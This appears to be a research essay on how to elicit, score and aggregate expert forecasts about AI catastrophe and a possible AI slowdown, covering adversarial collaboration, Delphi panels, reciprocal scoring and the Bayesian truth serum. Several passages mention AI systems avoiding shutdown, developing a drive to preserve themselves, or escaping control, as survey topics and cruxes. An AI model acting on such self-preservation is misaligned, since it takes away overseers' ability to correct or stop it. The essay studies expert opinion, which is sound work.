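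The experts also disagreed about how much one researcher contributes to progress. Expert 8 noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add one part in 6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work brings the field forward by about an hour and a half. Expert 9 thought the best researchers single-handedly account for a large amount of progress.

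This difference alone can determine whether taking the job raises or lowers the risk. Suppose that losing a year of safety work raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that an employee's influence on the company lowers it by 0.01 points. An average researcher adds about 0.0008 points of risk by speeding up AI, so taking the job lowers the risk overall. A researcher who speeds up AI a hundred times as much adds about 0.08 points, so taking the job raises it.

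Part of the disagreement was about what the question meant. Expert 5 mainly objected to publishing advances and attracting attention to them. Expert 1 said more about junior jobs, which teach useful skills, but thought raising money for an AI company or generating excitement about its results was probably bad. Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was harmful, and told students not to worry. The answers might have been closer if 80,000 Hours had asked about one specific job. Values also played some part, because Expert 5 considered some of this work unacceptable on grounds of duty as well as consequences.

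### How views change on the job

Expert 1 had noticed that people at companies working on capabilities tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy. Expert 1 guessed that much of this was due to wishful thinking and pressure to fit in, and recommended spending part of a career elsewhere. Expert 4 would not have been surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with AI researchers and came to believe the risk was overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

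These are two people's impressions, and new employees may also change their minds because they learn something. Organisers could ask people about a slowdown before they join a company and again a year later, then ask those whose views changed to explain why. They could show these reasons to people who have just accepted a similar job. If the new recruits find the reasons convincing, the change looks more like learning than conformity.

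### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to test their competing predictions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way to break deadlocked scientific debates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results.

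The institute recruited 22 people with sharply different views. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

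The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

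Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of how the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

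The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about how soon AI would do great harm and whether that harm would amount to extinction or permanent collapse.

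### What the cruxes could settle

The participants also looked for cruxes that would mostly be resolved by 2030. The one expected to bring the groups closest together was whether tests by the organisation now called METR would show that AI systems could operate independently, including by avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

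An invented example shows how resolving a crux could narrow the disagreement between experts. A concerned expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will pass a test of independence, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% if it passes and 4% if it fails, which gives 20% overall. A sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will pass, and puts the risk at 2% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't, or about 0.5% overall. Their estimates are now 19.5 points apart. The gap would grow to 22 points if AI passes, because the sceptic's estimate would rise only slightly, and shrink to 3.9 points if it fails. With an even chance of passing, the average gap would be 13 points, a third smaller than it is now.

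Each expert's present estimate already allows for both results of the test, so a crux such as whether AI passes it brings two experts closer on average only if they disagree about how likely AI is to pass. The small figure of 5% therefore suggests that the two groups either expected similar results or wouldn't change their minds much afterwards. Most of their disagreement came from background models.

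A crux can also teach one person a lot without bringing two people together. A common measure of this is the value of information, which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define as

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the person's present probability of catastrophe, q is the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty:

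H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a crux resolves "yes" at 20%. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The entropy of the forecast is 0.811 before the answer and 0.769 on average after it, so the answer removes about 5% of the person's uncertainty. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning this.

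One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. People may reasonably assume that if their peers change their minds, something important has happened. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else to do so, this crux provides no new evidence about AI. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum post, praises the project's list of cruxes but complains that readers still can't use them to improve their own understanding of the world.

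Finding good cruxes is hard even when organisers can check them. Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose cruxes for 293 questions from a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each crux was settled. The best models, from early 2026, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models generally scored higher, so newer ones may well do better. But organisers can't use market prices to check cruxes about a catastrophe in 2100.

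The collaboration focused on the level of risk and did not test whether the groups disagreed about any particular action. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People whose risk estimates differ by 20 percentage points could therefore support the same slowdown.

### AI as a tool or an agent

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar difference in background models. Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people could always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. In a second cluster of beliefs, based on a view of AI as an agent that might escape control, experts who thought that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think that technical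 researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These are clusters of beliefs rather than separate groups of people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster. 43% of the experts agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These two views can be consistent, because whether the risks are overstated depends on whose statements an expert has in mind.

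The clusters matched what people wanted to happen. On a five-point scale, experts who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. (Expected dates can divide people too, as the Summit on Existential Security's survey found.)

Field suggests that sceptics may often be unfamiliar with safety research. Of the experts, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

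But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also gave each expert one of four readings at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and there was no significant difference between the readings. A short passage is a weak test of what years of study would do, but these results give organisers little reason to expect that a briefing on AI safety would reduce disagreement on a panel.

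Differences between professions are harder to judge. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics and industry staff with the claim that people overstate the risks. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

### What three rounds left standing

In the Delphi method, panelists answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Before each new round, they see the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons for them. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings.

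*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2026 study by Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, used this method in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all three rounds. The experts rated how severe 24 AI risks were, who was most vulnerable to them, and who was responsible for dealing with them. For most questions, each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

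For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the study counted a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly the median (the supplement gives this second threshold as 50%). The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where a group's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

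Part of this difference comes from the scale. If the median is the highest possible answer, at least half the panel must have chosen it, which nearly satisfies the second condition, but a median in the middle of the scale can come from a panel in which few people chose the middle.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements about vulnerability mostly to questions of fact that better evidence could settle, and those about responsibility mostly to differences in values, such as how much to blame a company that supplied the computing power for a harmful system. Typical severity scores were close together, but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents.

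Some disagreement may also have come from the wording. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at about 22%, or 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than human extinction. The organisers kept the description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

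Further discussion might have reduced these disagreements. In later rounds, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Reading comments is also less demanding than answering an opponent, and the study recommends adversarial collaboration as a next step. The experience of 2023 suggests that such collaboration would help more with explaining the disagreements than with ending them.

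### When the average is nobody's view

If every participant in the adversarial collaboration had given their group's final median, the linear pool would have been about 10%, and nobody would have been within nine points of it. The logarithmic pool would have been 1.7%, also far from both groups. A funder who thinks each group is equally likely to be right can still use the 10% when deciding what to support, but a report that gave only this number would suggest a moderate consensus that doesn't exist.

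An average can hide disagreement about whether an action raises or lowers risk. Suppose 60 of 100 experts expect a slowdown to change the risk by −3 percentage points and 40 expect +2. The average is −1, which no expert estimated. Organisers should publish the whole distribution, for example as a chart with one dot per expert, and state that 40% expect the slowdown to raise the risk.

They should also look for the assumption that divides the camps. Suppose everyone agrees that the slowdown would lower the risk by 4 points if no careless rival took the lead, and raise it by 6 points if one did. The 60 experts put the chance of a rival taking the lead at 10%, and the 40 put it at 60%. These probabilities account for the whole disagreement:

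effect = −4 × (1 − chance of a rival leading) + 6 × (chance of a rival leading)

The effect is zero when the chance that a rival takes the lead is 40%. A decision-maker can now study how likely that is, which is a much narrower question than whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists. Organisers can test whether an assumption divides the two camps by asking everyone to estimate the effect twice, once supposing the assumption is true and once supposing it is false. If the camps then give similar answers, the assumption explains their disagreement; otherwise, something else divides them.

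### Ignorance or a better argument

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people must agree on probabilities if they started with the same ones, all know each other's current ones, and all know that everyone is rational. The paper notes that people may well not start with the same probabilities, and that it is hard for them to be sure of one another's honest estimates. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's forecasts and still disagreed, probably because they started from different assumptions or didn't fully trust each other's judgement.

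Disagreement is a sign of ignorance when neither camp has good evidence for the assumption they disagree about. If one camp puts the chance of a rival taking the lead at 10% and the other at 60%, and both rely on loose historical comparisons, an accurate summary is that the slowdown could plausibly change the risk by anything from −3 to +2 points. There could also be a relevant consideration that nobody has found yet.

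CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is often a poor way to express ignorance about AI risk. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three hidden sides, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Two people who answer with opposite ends of that range may know the same things about the die, and averaging their answers would not reveal the hidden sides.

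One camp probably has the better argument if it has evidence that the other camp accepts as relevant but can't explain. AI progress is a partial example. Superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did, which counts against the assumption that AI will change slowly. This is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, so it supports only one step of the concerned group's argument.

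Organisers can also give both camps' best arguments to well-informed people who have not taken a side, randomly assigning half to read each case first. If most move towards the same camp whichever case they read first, and can explain which claim persuaded them, that is some evidence that this camp has the better argument. If they end up as divided as the experts, the experts' disagreement is more likely due to ignorance.

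## Questions whose answers cannot be checked

Waiting to see what happens may never show which camp is right about how a strategic action affects the risk of catastrophe.

If the United States adopted a one-year slowdown, we would never see what would have happened without it, and we would learn little from the outcome we did see. Suppose one expert had put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 with the slowdown at 8%, and another at 13%. If no catastrophe occurred, someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should then favour the first by 51.4% to 48.6%, because the first had given that outcome a 92% chance and the second 87%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but there might be nobody left to use it. Either way, the evidence would arrive long after the government had to decide.

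The usual way of rewarding good forecasts also fails when a catastrophe would prevent payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm could not pay, so the adviser does best by answering 0%, whatever the real risk. An expert who expects a reward in 2100 for an accurate forecast of human extinction has the same incentive.

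A forecast of whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 can be checked in 2101, but a forecast of the effect of a slowdown can never be checked. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a tournament from August 2020 that included both types of question. Skilled forecasters predicted 280,000 deaths from COVID-19 in the United States that year, and the official count was later just under 379,000. They also predicted that a national mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 deaths, but nobody can count the deaths that a hypothetical mandate would have prevented.

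Organisers can handle questions fairly well when the answers are slow or expensive to check. As Lehmann notes, a small chance of checking an answer is enough to make honesty the best strategy, so someone who asks whether ten studies would replicate can repeat just one of them, chosen at random. Researchers can also measure the average effect of an action by trying it on many people or towns, but they can't do this for a worldwide slowdown because there is only one world to try it on.

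### Crucial considerations

If experts can't learn from the outcome that they were mistaken, they can all stay wrong indefinitely because they missed the same argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea or fact a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn our conclusions about what to do, not merely adjust them. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a hiker who carefully works out a route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose from the needle, so that reading the compass more carefully would not help.

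Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. The great benefits it could bring in medicine and clean energy are a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so we should not. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it instead, so perhaps we should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare.

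Further considerations reverse the conclusion again. People may start preparing seriously only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, which would give them more time. On the other hand, it may be safer for superintelligent AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because it could help control nanotechnology's dangers. That favours opposing the funding, but open opposition could alienate the scientists whose cooperation we need. Bostrom sees no reason to think the reversals end there.

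The arguments about an AI slowdown have a similar structure. Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would. He also wanted the leading project to be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. If the leader alone slowed down too early, it would lose some of that lead.

He suggests several reasons why such questions produce so many reversals, including a lack of experience. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but nobody has steered a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence. He advises avoiding hasty actions that can't be undone and putting more into looking for missing considerations. He also recommends changing one's mind less than a striking new argument seems to require, since another may soon point the other way.

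### A toy model of missing considerations

A simple model shows how much missing considerations could matter. Suppose the effect of a slowdown is the sum of K independent considerations, such as extra time for safety work or the chance that a rival catches up. Each adds a random amount to the risk or subtracts it, drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. They are therefore of similar size, and each is as likely to be good as bad. Experts know k of them and add those up correctly. The chance that the experts' total has the right sign is

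chance of the right sign = 1/2 + arcsin(√(k/K))/π

where the arcsine is in radians and √(k/K) is the correlation between the experts' total and the true one.

| Considerations known, out of 16 | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 12 | 83% |
| 15 | 92% |

The result for 8 out of 16 is easy to check without the formula. The experts get the sign wrong only if the eight unknown considerations, on balance, point the other way and also outweigh the eight known ones. Each of these two conditions has a probability of one half, so the experts are wrong a quarter of the time.

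If everyone knows the same four considerations, a poll has a 67% chance of getting the sign right, whether it includes ten people or ten thousand. Polling people who know different considerations helps. If two panels each know a separate four, averaging their estimates raises the chance to 75%, because the average reflects all eight. When experts who know four considerations learn a fifth, the sign of their total has about a 15% chance of reversing.

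The formula averages over close calls and clear ones. Suppose a typical consideration changes the risk by about 1 percentage point. If the four known considerations add up to 4 points, the chance that the sign is right is 88%. If they add up to half a point, the chance is 56%. This is another reason to ask experts for the size of an effect as well as its sign.

Real considerations differ in size, and experts probably notice the largest first, which would make their judgements more reliable than in the model. But experts may also misjudge the considerations they know about, whereas in the model they add these up perfectly. People who favour a slowdown may look harder for arguments that support it, so the known considerations may not be a fair sample. Real considerations also interact. For example, extra time for safety work is worth less if a careless rival takes the lead.

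Most importantly, nobody knows K. In the model, agreement among experts who know the same arguments doesn't show whether they have a 67% or a 92% chance of being right about a slowdown.

### Reciprocal scoring

Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways to reward people for good answers to uncheckable questions. These methods aim to encourage effort as well as honesty. In one experiment he describes, participants tried to identify which of two boxes was correct, and could do unpaid chores to see marbles drawn from the correct box. Those who bet on the true answer did the most chores, those who bet on other participants' choices did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest.

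The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. A well-known computer game used this to label images, rewarding two players who typed the same word. Lehmann illustrates the weakness with a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture. That player does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the exact species.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward good forecasts on questions whose answers cannot be checked. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They can pay as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens in 2100.

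Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why this might produce honest answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They could settle on any of these answers, since nobody gains by changing alone. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everybody to the same number, Bob and Charlie should do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same hopeful argument that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

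The assumption that experts who work seriously on a question will come to agree on one number is doubtful for AI risk. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still had very different estimates after eight weeks of such work.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group could win prizes by lottery.

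The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations relative to the average error of the lottery group, so lower numbers are better.

| Basis for the prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, which used only each person's middle estimate. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, it did slightly but significantly worse. Both methods clearly beat the lottery.

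This is good evidence that predicting a trusted panel can motivate people just as well as predicting the truth. But Lehmann notes that the participants predicted superforecasters, whereas the method is meant to have them predict one another. They probably expected the superforecasters to be nearly right, so looking for the truth was the obvious strategy. Anybody could also find useful public data on the questions. Neither condition clearly holds for questions about a slowdown, since superforecasters have no record on that sort of question.

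In the COVID-19 tournament, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies or packages of policies would affect deaths, and each team tried to predict the other's answers. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. However, this is weak evidence that they were right, because the prize rewarded agreement and both teams could read the same epidemiological models.

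Later research supported some of the ranking. The forecasters expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little. The forecasters expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The tournament's order was stricter than most real ones, which may explain the difference.

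Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that the typical difference was about 15%.

### When private knowledge doesn't pay

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to leave out evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams that share information will miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

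That works for an article anyone could find, but not for confidential information inside a company. Suppose a safety researcher has seen confidential tests and believes that a slowdown would lower the risk by 5 points. If the researcher expects the other team to estimate 1 point, they would earn the most by answering close to 1. The scheme would then lose the private evidence that was the main reason for consulting company staff. It would also lose new arguments, since in the toy model the only person to have found a fifth consideration would earn more by ignoring it.

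Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to pay forecasters when the answer cannot be checked. People forecast one after another, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the process has a fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the organisers pay most participants according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one, and give the last few a flat fee. An early participant with private evidence has a reason to reveal it, because it can influence everyone who follows.

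Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if participants are rational, start with the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. But experts on AI risk seem to start with very different beliefs and to have read many of the same papers. A sceptic who saw the previous participant raise the forecast sharply might conclude that this person was an alarmist, rather than that they had evidence the sceptic lacked.

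### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each option. The score for an answer is

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

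Suppose 30% of a panel answer that a slowdown would raise the risk, and the predicted share was 20%. That answer scores ln(30/20), or +0.41. The other 70% answer that it would lower the risk, and the predicted share was 80%, so their answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted.

The scheme relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do. Each person should therefore expect their own view to be the one whose popularity the group underestimates, so answering honestly is their best choice.

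This reasoning holds only if everyone else is honest, people start with the same beliefs and the group is large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites an example with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy, and notes that a prediction of 0% or 100% can bring an unlimited penalty. The size requirement matters for expert panels, which sometimes get only five or six answers to a question.

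According to Lehmann, researchers testing the truth serum usually assure participants that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. He calls this the "intimidation method". It can work well. In one experiment, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people who only imagined donating said they would give 77%. Those who imagined it after receiving the assurance said 47%. But such experiments measure the effect of the assurance rather than the scoring, and that effect would probably be the same if the organisers calculated no scores.

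The scores don't always measure accuracy. In a study of long-run energy prices, experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% got a high score, and so did those who predicted a rise of 51% or more, but those who predicted a rise of 26–50% got a negative score. No outcome could make the middle forecast the least accurate of the three.

A surprisingly common answer can also be wrong. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* raises the question of whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 10% of people believe it does and know that only about 10% agree with them, while everyone else expects only 2% to believe it. The false answer would then be much more common than predicted, and would score well.

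### Near-term proxy questions

A third approach is to score experts on a proxy question, one that will soon have an answer and should be related to the question that matters. To assess a slowdown, organisers might ask how many safety problems on an agreed list researchers will solve in 2027, or how far the best Chinese models will trail the leading American ones. A proxy question resembles a crux, but organisers use it to reward or rank experts rather than to bring their views closer together.

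Choice-matching is a formal version of this idea. Each expert chooses an answer to the uncheckable question and also makes a forecast that organisers can check. Part of the expert's reward depends on the accuracy of their own forecast, and the rest on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same answer. An expert who hid their real view would therefore be rewarded partly for forecasts they expect to be less accurate.

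A proxy question only works if experts believe that people with different views on the uncheckable question will make different forecasts on the proxy. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that asked how much residents would pay for new solar panels and used their spending on reforestation as the proxy. Only 54% of people in a separate survey thought that the two would rise together, and 25% thought that one would fall as the other rose. It may be just as hard to use a proxy to tell AI experts' views apart, because people who disagree about catastrophe often make similar forecasts for the next few years.

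A proxy can also measure the wrong skill. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes elusive, and the 2022 forecasting tournament found almost no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Proxy questions are most useful for testing one part of an argument. If an expert thinks a slowdown would help because safety research is progressing quickly, a forecast of that progress is a fair test of that claim, but not of whether the extra research would prevent a catastrophe.

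### Truth or knowledge of the consensus

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, including how likely such systems were to exist by 2040. The experts also predicted their own group's median answer, and some of their pay depended on how accurate their predictions were.

| Group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
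|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts underestimated their group's median by 18 points. Caviola and Saad suggest that the experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues did not, or that people may keep quiet about such views because of social pressure. The survey may also have attracted people with unusually high estimates. The forecasters overestimated their group's median, but there were only seven of them.

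If both groups had reported what they expected their peers to answer, the AI experts would have said about 32% and the forecasters about 30%. The groups would have appeared to nearly agree, although their actual medians were 50% and 15%. Reciprocal scoring might not have produced this result, because people would have known that their peers were also making predictions. But it does reward people for moving towards what they expect others to say.

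Experts' skill at predicting their peers' answers was also mostly unrelated to what they themselves believed. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations between this skill and the experts' other answers. Four were statistically significant, when we would expect two or three by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. They warn that experts who predicted their peers well may simply have had a good idea of who took part.

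The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, argues that these schemes elicit the truth only when finding it is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. If a survey asks for the capital of a state, most people will look for the right city. But someone who learns from old legal records that another city is the rightful capital will still do better by giving the usual answer. Hanson therefore expects the schemes to be good at producing standard, safe answers. To get closer to the truth, he suggests separating participants, wording questions in unusual ways and choosing people who learned about the subject by different routes.

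In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave less than a 10% chance to what happened on the question about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who answered 50% would have been far more accurate than either group, but a score based on agreement would have ranked that person near the bottom.

Agreement is still useful evidence where the crowd is usually close to the truth. Lehmann reports an analysis of two past tournaments. The analysis scored forecasts on resolved questions by their outcomes and forecasts on unresolved questions by their closeness to the crowd's. The combined scores identified skilled forecasters better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But nobody can show that the crowd is close to the truth about a slowdown. Organisers should therefore ask experts separately for their own estimate and for their prediction of the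 panel's median, and use the predictions to find misunderstandings rather than to correct the estimates.

### Whether to poll at all

A more basic objection is that a survey is the wrong tool for strategy. On this view, someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should reason backwards from that goal. They should work out what would have to happen to avoid one, find the main obstacles, list the available actions and look hard for flaws in each plan. The most valuable result would be a goal or an obstacle that nobody had thought of. A survey that asks people to rate familiar options can't produce either, and it may give old ideas more authority than they deserve.

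The toy model supports much of this objection. If the experts all know the same four considerations, an hour spent looking for a fifth is worth more than another hundred replies. Polling also takes time from the few dozen people who do this reasoning for a living.

But a poll can collect considerations as well as numbers. Suppose ten experts each know a random four of the 16 considerations. The chance that all ten miss any given one is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so together they would list about 15. In practice their lists would overlap much more, because they read the same work. Still, Caviola and Saad thought the written reasons in their survey were especially valuable, and expected them to cover far more ideas than any one person would.

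Open questions can reveal options that the organisers neglected, as when a respondent to the Summit on Existential Security's survey asked for a slowdown or pause to be its own category. Polls can also show where reasoning is most needed, for example on how a rival would respond to a slowdown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

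Organisers can combine the two methods by asking each expert for an estimate, the three considerations that affected it most, and one consideration they think their colleagues have missed. They can then give the full list of considerations to a small group that reasons back from the goal, and ask the experts again once that group has finished.
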